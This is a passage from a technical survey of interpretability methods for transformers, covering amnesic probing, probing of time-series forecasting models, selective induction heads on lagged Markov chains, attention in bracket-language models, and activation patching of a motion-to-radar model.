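Fresh random labels for every example are a much weaker control. A probe can't learn anything from them that carries over to new data, so even a powerful one stays at chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean the representation encodes the property. But selectivity doesn't address correlation between steps, so the head that copies only the current temperature would score far above a random-label control at lag 10.

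### Testing use by erasing the information

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the event can be decoded from the head's output. Later layers may ignore it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method's weaknesses and treats causal claims as a separate problem from the choice of controls and probes. To test whether later layers use this information, researchers can erase it and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

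In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property on BERT's final vectors, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe could do little better than always giving the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before erasure was about 94% because it could see the words it had to predict.

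| Property | Probe accuracy, in % | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure, in % | After removing random directions, in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
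| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted, erasure lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 points for phrase ends, so the result also depends on the task.

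"Amnesic Probing" reports no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, though six properties are too few to rule one out. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. That destroys nearly everything, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares this iterative procedure with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property with the iterative procedure. This never happened with the other two methods. For a yes-or-no event, LEACE has to remove only one direction, which matters when a head's output has just 64 dimensions.

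We could test whether the model uses the lag-60 event in head F's output by erasing that event and asking the model about near and far events. If the model does use it, accuracy should fall on far events and hold on near ones, while erasing a random direction instead should have little effect. This test is narrower than removing F because it leaves the rest of F's output in place. If accuracy doesn't change, other heads may supply the same event, and the next step is to erase it from all these heads' outputs at once.

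### Which component makes temporal properties readable

Probing single heads makes sense only if attention is important to the model, which isn't always true in forecasting. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) compared attention with the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. They trained several forecasting models on eight datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use. They probed each model at the embedding (the input to the first layer), after attention, and after the feed-forward layer. A component's gain is the rise in accuracy between the probe before it and the probe after it.

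Their main model, PatchTST, handles each variable separately. It cuts the last 336 readings into 42 overlapping patches of 16 readings, treats each patch as a token, and forecasts the next 96 readings. The probes covered 15 temporal properties. Eight concern a patch's own readings or trend, four concern its position or relation to other patches, and three are numerical values, such as the next patch's mean. One of the 15 was uninformative because always giving the most common answer did as well as the probe.

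PatchTST's embedding is a linear function of the readings, so a linear probe can read some properties there. It identified whether a patch rises or falls with 95–100% accuracy. Other properties involve squares of the readings, and a linear probe can't read them until a component computes them. The main results average over three of these: a patch's variance, its roughness from one reading to the next, and how evenly its power spreads over frequencies. The probe sorts patches into four equal groups, so chance is 25%. Its accuracy at the embedding was 28–55%.

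| Model | Gain from attention, in points | Gain from feed-forward layer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| PatchTST, attention removed after training | 0 | 27.4 |
| PatchTST, trained without attention | 0 | 28.8 |
| PatchTST with one reading per token | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| iTransformer | 13.8 | 5.5 |

These are gains in the first layer, averaged over the eight datasets. In PatchTST, the feed-forward layer gained more than attention on every dataset, and its average gain was 3.2 times as large. The ratio was only 1.3 on the weather data. On one electricity dataset, the feed-forward layer gained 3.8 points and attention gained nothing.

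Whether the study could detect this depended on the probe. On four datasets, a probe with a hidden layer scored 91–99% at the embedding, before any component had acted. It could recover the 16 readings and calculate their variance itself, so neither component appeared to contribute. Kim and Kim chose linear probes because PatchTST's forecast is also a linear function of its final state. The gains therefore show where a property becomes linearly readable, not where the information first appears.

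The random-label probe never exceeded 26.4%, but Kim and Kim point out that it stays at chance by construction and doesn't measure a probe's capacity. They also split overlapping patches at random between training and test data, which could inflate scores, though a linear probe with about 500 parameters has little capacity to memorise 168,000 training patches.

A probe can easily suggest communication between steps even when none occurs. Kim and Kim probed for whether a patch resembles the next one. In the model with attention removed, no patch receives anything from another, yet the feed-forward layer raised the probe's accuracy by 18.5 points. Neighbouring patches share eight of their 16 readings, so each already contains half of the other.

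### Forecasting without attention

Removing attention from the trained PatchTST raised its average forecast error by 14.4%. Training the model without attention from the start raised the average error by only 2.0%, and by at most 5.4% on any dataset. The trained model therefore relied on attention, but a model trained without it could learn to forecast almost as well.

The probes didn't predict that reliance. On one dataset, attention's gain was 0.2 points, yet removing attention raised the error by 11.4%. Attention may have supplied something the three properties don't cover, or later layers may have failed on unfamiliar inputs. The opposite mismatch appeared in the version with one reading per token, where attention had the larger gain but removing the feed-forward layers did more damage on all four datasets tested. On one of them, the error rose by 41.4% without the feed-forward layers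 and by 5.8% without attention.

The study also tried to test individual properties by erasing them, but the result was inconclusive. In the larger models, the iterative procedure removed 33–94% of the state's 128 dimensions. Erasure did more damage than a random-label control in six of nine cases and less in the other three.

Kim and Kim use their findings to interpret earlier results that seem contradictory. DLinear, a one-layer linear model, beat early forecasting transformers that used one token per time step. PatchTST then put transformers ahead again by using patches. TSMixer and PatchMLP kept the patches, dropped self-attention and still forecast well. RAM, which removed attention from PatchTST and retrained it, reported that error rose by 2.2% on average, close to Kim and Kim's 2.3% on the same seven datasets.

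Their explanation is that the feed-forward layer can compare the readings within a patch but has nothing to compare when a token holds only one. In PatchTST, cutting the token to one reading nearly eliminated the feed-forward layer's gain. With two readings, the gain was 13 to 31 points on the four datasets tested, although those probes covered two readings rather than 16. The explanation applies only partly to the early transformers, whose tokens also mixed variables and neighbouring steps.

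Attention is used differently in other designs. In CATS, it is the only path from the input to the forecast, so removing it raised the error by an average of 133%. In iTransformer, each token holds one variable's whole history, so attention combines variables, not time steps. Its gain was 2.5 times that of the feed-forward layer, but this isn't evidence about short or long lags. Part of the gain may also reflect the labels, which depend on each variable's average and spread. The model removes both before it forms the tokens, and attention may partly recover them from other variables.

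A clean attention peak one patch back, even on every dataset, would not be enough to show that a PatchTST head is a short-lag monitor. Half of the readings in that patch are also in the current patch, and a model with no heads forecasts nearly as well. Training a version without attention is therefore a useful check before naming heads in a forecasting model. If the error barely rises, the task doesn't require a short-lag or long-lag head, even if the trained model uses one.

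Kim and Kim left tests of individual heads to future work, and none of the properties they probed is an event at a chosen lag. The closest is a property they added to the original 15, which compares a patch's trend with that of the eight patches before it. Attention gained 2.1 points on this property and the feed-forward layer gained 5.8, even though the feed-forward layer can't move information between patches. The larger PatchTST models have 16 heads in each of three layers, and a probe by lag could show whether any of these heads specialise. The inserted events would have to be at least two patches back, where patches no longer overlap the current one.

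## Trying the reading on tasks whose lags are known

Suppose a heatmap, an ablation and a probe all suggest that a head brings in events from 60 steps back. We can rarely check this on natural data, because nobody knows which lags the data require, but we can check it on an artificial task, where the designer chooses the lag. A method that gives the wrong answer there is unlikely to be right on weather records or English text.

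We can build such a task by making each step depend on exactly one earlier step, at a lag we choose. It helps to use several lags and keep everything else about the sequences the same. We should also calculate the best possible prediction and check that the trained model comes close to it, since a model that hasn't learned the task may not use the lag at all.

### Sequences with a hidden lag

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) builds a task of this kind from Markov chains. In an ordinary Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it, and a table lists the probability of every transition. In this task, each symbol depends on the one k steps back. The lag k varies between sequences, but the table is always the same. A sequence with lag 2 is therefore two separate chains, one on the odd steps and one on the even steps.

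The model receives up to 128 symbols from an alphabet of five and predicts the next one. It can learn the table during training, but it has to infer the lag separately for each sequence. An ordinary induction head would not be enough, because it searches for a matching token, not a lag. The best possible predictor averages the lags' predictions, weighted by how probable each lag is given the symbols so far. A model could also count what follows each combination of recent symbols, but with lags up to 3 it would have to estimate 5⁴ = 625 probabilities from at most 128 symbols.

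### Three layers that infer the lag

D'Angelo and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand so that it solves the task with attention alone. In an invented example of how it works, there are two symbols, A and B, and each symbol repeats the one it depends on with probability 0.9. The lag is either 1 or 2, and the sequence so far is A A A B A B.

| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
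|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A | B | A | B | |
| Probability if the lag is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Probability if the lag is 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Lag 1's share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lag 2's share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

**Layer 1** compares the lags at each step. Its head attends to every candidate lag at once, and the weight it gives to each is that lag's share of the total probability:

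share of lag k = P(s_(i−k) → s_i) / Σ_m P(s_(i−m) → s_i)

At step 5, the symbol is A. The symbol one step back is B, which leads to A with probability 0.1, and the symbol two steps back is A, which leads to A with probability 0.9. The head therefore puts 0.1 of its weight on step 4 and 0.9 on step 3. Every step carries a label for its position, so later layers can read these weights from the head's output.

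**Layer 2** averages the records over the past using two heads, one for steps 6 and 4 and the other for steps 5 and 3. Averaging all the records in one head would mix the two lags, because step 5 stores its lag-1 share in the slot for step 4, and step 6 stores its lag-2 share in the same slot. The average in each head is 0.3 for lag 1 and 0.7 for lag 2.

**Layer 3** chooses between the candidates. If r_k is the average share of lag k, the head gives that lag's candidate the weight

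w_k = exp(β r_k) / Σ_m exp(β r_m)

With β = 5, lag 2 gets a weight of 0.88. D'Angelo and colleagues use β = 100 in their construction, which gives lag 2 nearly all the weight. The head then copies the A from step 5, and the output layer uses the table to predict another A with probability 0.9. If the head had selected lag 1, it would have copied the B from step 6, and the output layer would have predicted B. On the sequence A A B B A A, the averages are reversed and the head selects lag 1.

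The best possible predictor multiplies the probabilities in each row instead of averaging shares. It calculates that lag 2 is 81 times as likely as lag 1 and predicts A with probability 0.89, so the construction is very close to optimal here. Showing that averaging shares always picks the right lag in the long run is harder. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the true lag has at least as high an expected share as any other when there are only two lags, or when the candidate symbols are independent. For the general case, they checked 1,000 random tables numerically, using 12 lags between 1 and 30, and the true lag always had the highest expected share.

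### How closely trained models match the construction

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained three-layer transformers from scratch and compared their attention maps with those of the construction. With training lags of 3, 5 and 7, and a test sequence with lag 3, the maps for layers 1 and 3 were nearly identical to the constructed ones. In layer 2, the trained models had a somewhat different arrangement of diagonals, probably because there are many valid ways to combine the records. The paper also reports close agreement for training lags {1, 2}, and shows maps for {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4} on test sequences with each of the training lags. In these maps, the band in layer 3 moves to the correct position when the lag of the sequence changes.

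The comparison of maps is visual, but other results support it. In layer 1, the trained models' attention followed the logarithm of the transition table, as the construction requires, so the match extends to how strongly the head favours one candidate over another. Two-layer models failed on lags {1, 2, 3} with all four head arrangements tested, and adding layers beyond three didn't help. Both results fit an algorithm with three successive stages.

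The match is weaker in layer 2. With a single head there, the construction can use only about 42 of the 125 available records for lags {1, 2, 3} and 128 symbols. Trained models with one head predicted better than the construction, so they must combine the evidence in some other way. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained models with fewer heads than lags, layers 1 and 3 still looked like the construction, but they could not interpret layer 2. Standard transformers also matched the best performance with a running state of only 64 numbers. The construction reserves a separate slot for each of the 128 positions, so these models must store the records more compactly, in a way that their attention maps don't show.

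### A head whose lag changes with the sequence

The offset of the head in layer 3 varies with the sequence. It is 1 on one sequence and 2 on the next, counted from the symbol the head helps to predict. A time profile counts from the current step, which is one step before the predicted symbol, so these offsets appear there as lags 0 and 1. Layer 1 compares symbols that have already appeared, so its bands lie at the true lags. Any comparison of the two layers has to allow for this one-step shift.

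Once there is enough evidence about the lag, the layer-3 head selects one of the last two symbols on every sequence. But if half the test sequences have each lag, its average time profile shows a weight of 0.5 at lag 0 and 0.5 at lag 1, just like the profile of a head that blends the two symbols equally. In the A-and-B example, when the last two symbols differ, the selective head predicts one of them with probability 0.9, while a blending head would predict A with probability 0.5.

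Averaging causes this artefact, as it did for heads that read their lag from a number token, but splitting the profile by the current token doesn't fix it here because the lag depends on the whole history. We have to compute the profile separately for each sequence. The weight at lag 0 would then be near 1 on some sequences and near 0 on others. On natural data, where we can't sort sequences by their true lag, such a two-humped distribution would be reason to suspect a selective head.

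Blocking only lag 0 in the layer-3 head should reveal the selection, because the head would then fail on lag-1 sequences but work normally on lag-2 sequences. Removing the whole head wouldn't reveal it, because predictions at every lag depend on that head.

The heads in layer 2 are also easy to mislabel. With lags 1 and 2, each head spreads its weight evenly over every second step of the past, so at step 128 one of them has an average lag of 62 steps. Its profile would suggest a long-lag monitor, but the head is only collecting evidence about short dependencies, as the data contain none longer than two steps. With lags {1, 2, 3}, the construction has three heads in this layer, and each collects evidence about all three lags from a different third of the steps, so it would be wrong to assign one lag to each head. With lags {1, 3, 4}, the construction needs four heads because of the spacing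 between the lags, so the number of heads needn't match the number of lags.

### Many attention patterns for one bracket task

In the Markov task, training usually led to recognisable patterns in layers 1 and 3. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where it didn't. Its models learn a Dyck language, which consists of sequences of correctly nested brackets, with a limit on nesting depth. After "[()()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because the last unmatched opening bracket is the "[" four steps before the final ")". We know the relevant lag at every step here too, although it varies.

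The obvious algorithm keeps a stack of open brackets, and a head that implements it would attend to the last unmatched one. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such heads in 2020. Wen and colleagues prove that a model can do without them. Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers that meet three conditions:

- The first layer's output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth.
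- Every bracket's value vector still contributes something after normalisation.
- The model's predictions are optimal, by squared error, on sequences of every length.

The second layer must then satisfy a balance condition. For an opening bracket and its closing partner, the difference between their attention scores,

q · k_open − q · k_close

has to be the same whichever closing bracket the query q comes from. The reason is that a matched pair has no bearing on what comes next, so its two contributions have to cancel. If they left a remainder, inserting enough matched pairs would eventually drown out the unmatched bracket. Conversely, for suitable first-layer outputs, the balance condition is enough for a perfect model, provided that a large six-layer feed-forward network follows the attention.

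Uniform attention meets the condition, because all its scores are equal. After "[", a uniform head gives each of the five brackets and the starting token a weight of 1/6. Let the value of "[" at depth 1 be u, the value of "(" at depth 2 be v, the value of its closing partner be −v, and the value of the starting token be zero. The head's output is

(u + v − v + v − v) / 6 = u/6

Normalisation restores the vector's length, and the feed-forward network predicts "]" as the closing bracket. The head's heatmap doesn't show the lag of four. A contribution profile based on length wouldn't show it either, because all the brackets' vectors can be equally long. Changing the input does reveal the lag, because replacing the "[" with "(" changes the model's prediction to ")".

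Two further theorems extend the argument. The first shows that a nearly optimal model must be nearly balanced, but its conditions are far too strict to meet in practice. With the experiments' settings, it applies only to sequences longer than 32 brackets and requires a loss below about 10⁻³⁹. The second shows that pruning a large enough random transformer can produce two models that compute different functions but share any one weight matrix we choose. This is a reason to doubt claims about a model that rest on a single weight matrix, though the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such pairs.

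Wen and colleagues therefore also trained two-layer models, with one head per layer, on sequences with two types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of four. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on sequences as long as those in training, but most of their attention maps did not look like a stack, and the maps changed with the random initialisation. To measure this variation, they summed the squared differences between two models' attention weights on a sequence of 16 brackets and averaged the result over 40 initialisations.

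| Model | Average difference between maps |
|---|---|
| With position encoding | 2.20 |
| Without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention maps | 2.85 |

The first two values are close to the value for random maps, but they are hard to interpret alone. Two heads that put all their weight on different steps at one position differ by 2 there, so 2.20 could mean total disagreement at about one position or mild disagreement at many. The third value is for the restricted models, which the main theorem covers, and their maps hardly varied between initialisations. They did vary when Wen and colleagues changed the learning rate or the way the first layer encoded type and depth. The theorem allows many solutions, but how many of them training finds depends on the set-up.

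The models also had not fully learned the rule, because they did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. A training penalty that encouraged balance improved their accuracy at those lengths. Some of the variety may therefore come from different imperfect solutions that happen to work on short sequences.

A tidy attention pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to output its input unchanged, and some of its heads attended only to closing brackets. That pattern doesn't explain how the model copies, since the model can pass each token along the running state without any attention.

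Stack-like heads do appear in some trained models. In the two-layer bracket model in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), the second-layer head gives the most weight to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' claim that interpretable patterns can be infrequent. They also accept that researchers can work out the circuit of a particular trained model by studying its components together.

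*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a later paper, gives less reason for optimism about that. It finds that several different circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour without error. Several algorithms also passed a causal test perfectly, meaning that swapping internal activity between inputs changed the output exactly as each algorithm predicted. Combining components and intervening on them narrows the possible explanations, but may still leave more than one.

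### When a match to a construction is good evidence

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that a trained model uses a proposed algorithm, because any model that has learned the Markov task well makes nearly the same predictions, whatever happens inside it. Similar attention maps in a single layer are also weak evidence, particularly when the pattern is common, such as uniform attention or a band at lag 1. A match is weaker evidence if the researchers wrote the construction after seeing the trained maps, because they could have adjusted it until it fit.

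A match is stronger evidence when the construction makes specific predictions that a different algorithm would probably get wrong. For the selective head, the best evidence is that the band in layer 3 moves with the lag of the sequence while layer 1 keeps attending to all the candidate lags. The agreement with the logarithm of the transition table is also hard to explain by chance. Failures are just as informative, as when the trained one-head models outperformed the one-head construction. The construction therefore can't fully explain those models, even though two of their three layers appear to match it.

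A sequence whose lag changes halfway would be another test. The construction gives all past evidence equal weight, so layer 3 should switch to the new lag when its running total overtakes the old lag's, which we can calculate for each sequence. A model that gave more weight to recent evidence would switch earlier, although its maps on ordinary sequences might look much the same.

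## A worked case: early-frame and late-frame heads in a motion-to-radar model

*LAWFUL*, presented at a 2026 workshop, studies a transformer that uses a person's movements to predict what a radar would record. A known physical law relates the movements to the radar signal, so the model can be checked against an independent standard. Two of the model's heads appear to specialize, one in the start of each one-second window and the other in the end. The study examines these heads with heatmaps, patching and probes, and the results don't fully agree.

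### From body markers to a radar spectrum

*MoCap2Radar* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2025) introduced the motion-to-radar design. A motion-capture system tracks 53 reflective markers on a walker's body while a Doppler radar records the same walk. The model takes the markers' positions over 256 frames, or one second, and predicts how much power the radar receives at each frequency during that second.

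In the version that *LAWFUL* studies, a spatial transformer relates the markers within each frame, and then a temporal transformer relates the frames to each other. Each transformer has one layer with eight heads and a feed-forward network (MLP), which makes 18 components in total. The model then combines all 256 frames into one spectrum.

The Doppler law says that a moving object shifts the radar's frequency by

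f = 2v / λ

where v is the radial velocity (the speed towards or away from the radar) and λ is the wavelength. In the original paper, Chen and colleagues give a wavelength of 5.18 cm, so a speed of 1 m/s shifts the frequency by about 39 Hz. The training data contain neither v nor f as a separate quantity.

One frame shows how far a marker is from the radar but not how fast it is moving. Estimating its speed takes two distances and the time between them:

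v ≈ (r₂ − r₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The best gap depends on the motion. At 0.1 m/s, a marker moves 0.8 mm in two frames, which is about the size of the error in motion capture. Over the full second it moves 10 cm, which is easy to measure. But a hand that swings out and back within the second ends where it started, so you need a shorter gap to measure its speed.

A companion study confirms that temporal attention matters, though ordinary prediction error barely shows it. In *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) replaced temporal attention with simple averaging over frames in a closely related model. The error in the predicted spectrum rose only from 4.82 to 4.95 dB, but a score for whether predictions scale correctly with speed fell from 0.92 to −1.12, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant. With only spatial attention disabled, the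 score was 0.97.

### Two heads at the ends of the window

The heatmaps in *LAWFUL* average the attention weights over 200 windows from a random walk that the model never saw in training. Head 6 of the temporal transformer favours the earliest frames, most strongly when the current frame is in the first half of the window. Head 7 favours the latest frames, most strongly when the current frame is in the second half.

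These preferences are for positions in the window, not fixed lags, so a time profile would spread them over many lags. The original design has no causal mask, so head 7 can also attend forwards, for example from frame 150 to the last frame, 106 steps ahead. The model adds a code for the frame number to its input, which lets a head locate the ends of the window directly.

It is tempting to call head 6 a monitor for the start of the motion and head 7 a monitor for its end, with a later component subtracting one position from the other. This would be a sensible way to find the average velocity. When we add up the changes in distance from frame to frame, all the intermediate positions cancel:

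(r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂) + … + (r₂₅₆ − r₂₅₅) = r₂₅₆ − r₁

In the paper's account, each head needs the other to make the comparison. The maps are also consistent with each head being useful on its own. The running state at each frame already contains that frame's positions, so head 6 could help compare the current frame with the start, and head 7 could help compare it with the end.

### Which components carry the response to speed

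To test the components, *LAWFUL* creates altered copies of each walk. It multiplies the radial part of every marker's motion by a factor α and leaves the sideways part unchanged. According to the Doppler law, every frequency shift should then also be multiplied by α. The study summarises each predicted spectrum by its centroid, the average frequency weighted by power, and calculates the slope m(α) of the altered centroids against the original ones. The score is, in effect,

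M = 1 − Σ (m(α) − α)² / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average factor. The intact model scores 0.988.

Sufficiency patching runs the model on the original walk but gives a chosen set of components their activity from the altered walk. If the prediction changes as it does for the altered walk, those components are enough to produce the response. Necessity patching keeps the chosen set at its original activity and gives every other component its activity from the altered walk. If the set is necessary, this should block the response.

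Both results are shortfalls from 0.988, and a shortfall can be larger than 0.988 because the score has no lower limit. If the prediction didn't respond at all, m would be 1 for every α. The shortfall would then be about 3.2 for factors spread evenly from −1.16 to 1.16, the range that *LAWFUL* derives from the radar's speed limit, and about 3.4 for the ten factors from 0.1 to 1.0 in the companion study.

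A greedy search builds up the circuits by repeatedly adding the component that most reduces the sufficiency shortfall.

| Circuit | Sufficiency shortfall | Same, with random source | Necessity shortfall | Same, with random source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal MLP, heads 6 and 7 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| + temporal head 1 | 0.35 | 2.11 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| + spatial MLP | 0.24 | 2.39 | 3.08 | 2.17 |
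| + temporal head 4 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 3.19 | 2.03 |
| + temporal heads 0 and 2, spatial head 4 | 0.09 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.23 |

The largest circuit contains nine of the 18 components and recovers 91% of the intact score. The score squares the errors, so this doesn't mean the circuit carries 91% of the response. If a circuit passes on the same fraction of the change at every α, a shortfall of 0.09 means it carries a little over 80% of the response, and a shortfall of 0.49 means it carries about 60%.

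The random-source controls patch the same components with activity from a different, randomly chosen window altered by the same factor. The sufficiency shortfall is much larger with these sources, so the circuit has to receive activity from the matching walk, and an arbitrary disturbance at these locations would not produce the result. The controls don't show whether other components would work as well, because they change only the source. Patching random sets of three or nine components with matching activity would test that.

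Heads 6 and 7 are the only heads in the smallest circuit, but the circuit also includes the temporal MLP, so it doesn't cleanly test whether these two heads are enough. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that a later component copied from another run carries the effects of all the earlier components in that run. The MLP reads the output of all eight temporal heads, so patching it brings in their combined effect, including that of the heads outside the circuit. Patching the MLP alone leaves a shortfall of 1.30, the smallest for any single component. A better test would be to patch only heads 6 and 7 and let the MLP recompute its output.

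The nine-component circuit also follows the law closely for factors between 0 and 1, but it departs from it sooner than the full model when α is negative and the walker's radial motion reverses. *LAWFUL* suggests that components outside the circuit may handle the change of sign. When the researchers removed all radial motion and scaled only the sideways motion, the model, the circuit and the remaining components responded little, as the law requires. With the body still, however, the circuit deviated slightly from zero and the remaining components substantially.

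### What the heads' outputs contain

A linear probe on the input to the temporal transformer explains only 2% of the variance in the markers' radial velocities (R² = 0.019). Probes on single heads in the nine-component circuit reach an R² of at most 0.213, but a probe on all the circuit's heads together reaches 0.761. A probe on the temporal MLP reaches 0.556, which falls to 0.0004 when the researchers replace the attention output with its average. Attention therefore makes velocity linearly readable, and the MLP gets its velocity information from the attention output.

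The joint probe uses more numbers than a probe on one head, which uses 32. But size alone is a poor explanation for its success, because a probe on the temporal transformer's input uses 256 numbers and recovers almost nothing. A gap of eight windows separates the training and test data. Windows start 32 frames apart, so the gap is just long enough to prevent shared frames from inflating the result.

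We would expect a high joint score if some heads carry early positions and others late ones. Two positions determine a marker's velocity, but it is hard to infer from one, because a marker 3 m from the radar could be moving in either direction. However, the separate scores of the circuit's seven heads add up to 0.64. If the heads carried uncorrelated information about velocity, a joint probe would score 0.64 without comparing anything across heads. The increase from 0.64 to 0.761 suggests that combining the heads helps somewhat, but less than the contrast between 0.213 and 0.761 implies.

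A probe on heads 6 and 7 alone would test the early-late account more directly. Their separate scores are 0.152 and 0.066, which sum to about 0.22, so a joint score far above that would support the account. *LAWFUL* doesn't report a joint score for this pair.

Velocity is partly readable from the components outside the circuit, which together reach 0.347. Patching them barely moves the centroid, so the model makes little use of that velocity information for this response.

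### Patterns against values

*LAWFUL* also patches the heads' attention patterns and values separately. When the circuit's heads together use patterns from the altered walk and values from the original walk, the shortfall is 0.35. With altered values and original patterns, it is 1.31. By the same rough conversion as before, the patterns account for about two-thirds of the response and the values for a little over a third.

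This result counts against the simplest version of that reading, in which head 6 always attends to the first frame and head 7 to the last. Suppose a marker starts 2 m from the radar and ends 3 m away. If we slow the motion to α = 0.3, the marker ends at 2.3 m, and the difference between its first and last distances falls from 1 m to 0.3 m. Under this reading, the attention patterns stay the same and only the values change, so value patching should recover the response and pattern patching should have no effect.

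The paper interprets its result as adaptive temporal differentiation, in which the patterns select which frames to compare, with short gaps for fast motion and longer gaps for slow motion. This explains why the patterns would change with speed, but it doesn't fully explain the patching result. In the pattern test, the gap comes from the slowed walk while the positions come from the original one. A longer gap would make the difference in position larger, which wouldn't look like a slower walk. Dividing that difference by the gap in a later component wouldn't look like one either, because it would give the original speed.

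Later components probably have to get speed from the attention weights themselves for pattern patching to work so well. For example, when a head attends across a long gap, they might represent the walk as slow. The weights could also encode speed in another way, as in an invented example where a head compares only the first and last frames and its score rises by 1 for each extra metre from the radar. The values contain only a label, 0 for the first frame and 1 for the last, so the head's output equals the weight on the last frame.

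| Walk | Extra distance at the last frame | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 m | 0.73 |
| Slowed to α = 0.3 | 0.3 m | 0.57 |
| Standing still | 0 m | 0.50 |

The output reflects speed although the values never change. Patching in the slowed walk's pattern gives 0.57, exactly as in the slowed walk.

The published maps can't distinguish these mechanisms, because averaging over 200 windows removes any relation between a window's speed and its attention pattern. One could sort the windows by speed and direction and plot the weights for each group. If the paper's explanation is right, the frames the heads compare should be further apart in slower windows.

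### Head 2 and the order of the search

Like head 6, head 2 favours early frames. It has the best probe score of any single head, but it appears only in the largest circuit.

| Temporal head | Probe R² | Whole head patched in | Only its pattern | Only its values | Head held at original activity | Components in the first circuit that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 4.54 | 3.06 | 3.48 | 0.114 | 9 |
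| 1 | 0.042 | 3.98 | 2.68 | 3.56 | 0.155 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 4.55 | 3.14 | 3.54 | 0.126 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 4.71 | – | – | 0.085 | None |
| 4 | 0.057 | 4.45 | 3.45 | 3.28 | 0.120 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 4.18 | – | – | 0.089 | None |
| 6 | 0.152 | 3.00 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 0.251 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.066 | 3.31 | 2.34 | 3.33 | 0.264 | 3 |

The middle four columns show shortfalls. Head 2 ranks first by probe score, seventh of eight when patched in alone, and fourth when held back alone. Head 7 has a weak probe score but the largest necessity shortfall. Someone who chose heads by probe score would have started with head 2 and largely overlooked head 7.

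The columns aren't fully comparable. For all six heads with both results, patching the whole head leaves a larger shortfall than patching only its pattern, and for most of them it does worse than no response at all. This may be because the whole-head test freezes the temporal MLP, while the pattern test may let it respond. The patched head's values, which come from one walk, may also conflict with the other heads' values, which come from another.

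*LAWFUL* raises the possibility that head 2 enters late because it duplicates head 6. Suppose the search has already added the MLP and head 7. Adding head 6 lowers the shortfall to 0.49, while adding head 2 instead would lower it to 0.52 (an invented figure), so the search picks head 6. Because head 6 covers the early frames, head 2 would now add almost nothing, and the search adds head 1 next, which lowers the shortfall to 0.35.

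The search is also nested, so each circuit contains the previous one. It tests only newly added components for pruning, so it never reconsiders head 6. As with the greedy removals described earlier, a tiny advantage could put head 6 in every circuit and head 2 only in the last.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found this problem. It extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated extractions under the same conditions, but worked about equally well across conditions. The paper attributes the variation in structure to greedy pruning, which has to choose between redundant connections and can do so based on small differences. It recommends repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that most runs select.

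*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a toy model in which either of two heads was enough on its own, and none of the three search methods it tested found both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that the existing methods it compared also missed such alternatives, and that trying more combinations of interventions quickly takes too much compute in large models. The motion-to-radar model has only 18 components, so testing the few combinations that matter here would take little compute.

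The single-head results suggest that heads 2 and 6 are at least not exact duplicates. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, when either of two components is enough, patching in either one alone should restore the behaviour, but head 2 does much worse than head 6. However, if the comparison needs both an early head and a late head, neither early head can do much alone. A more informative test is to patch in the temporal MLP, head 7 and head 2, and compare the result with the 0.49 for the same circuit with head 6. If the search added head 7 before head 6, it has already calculated this figure.

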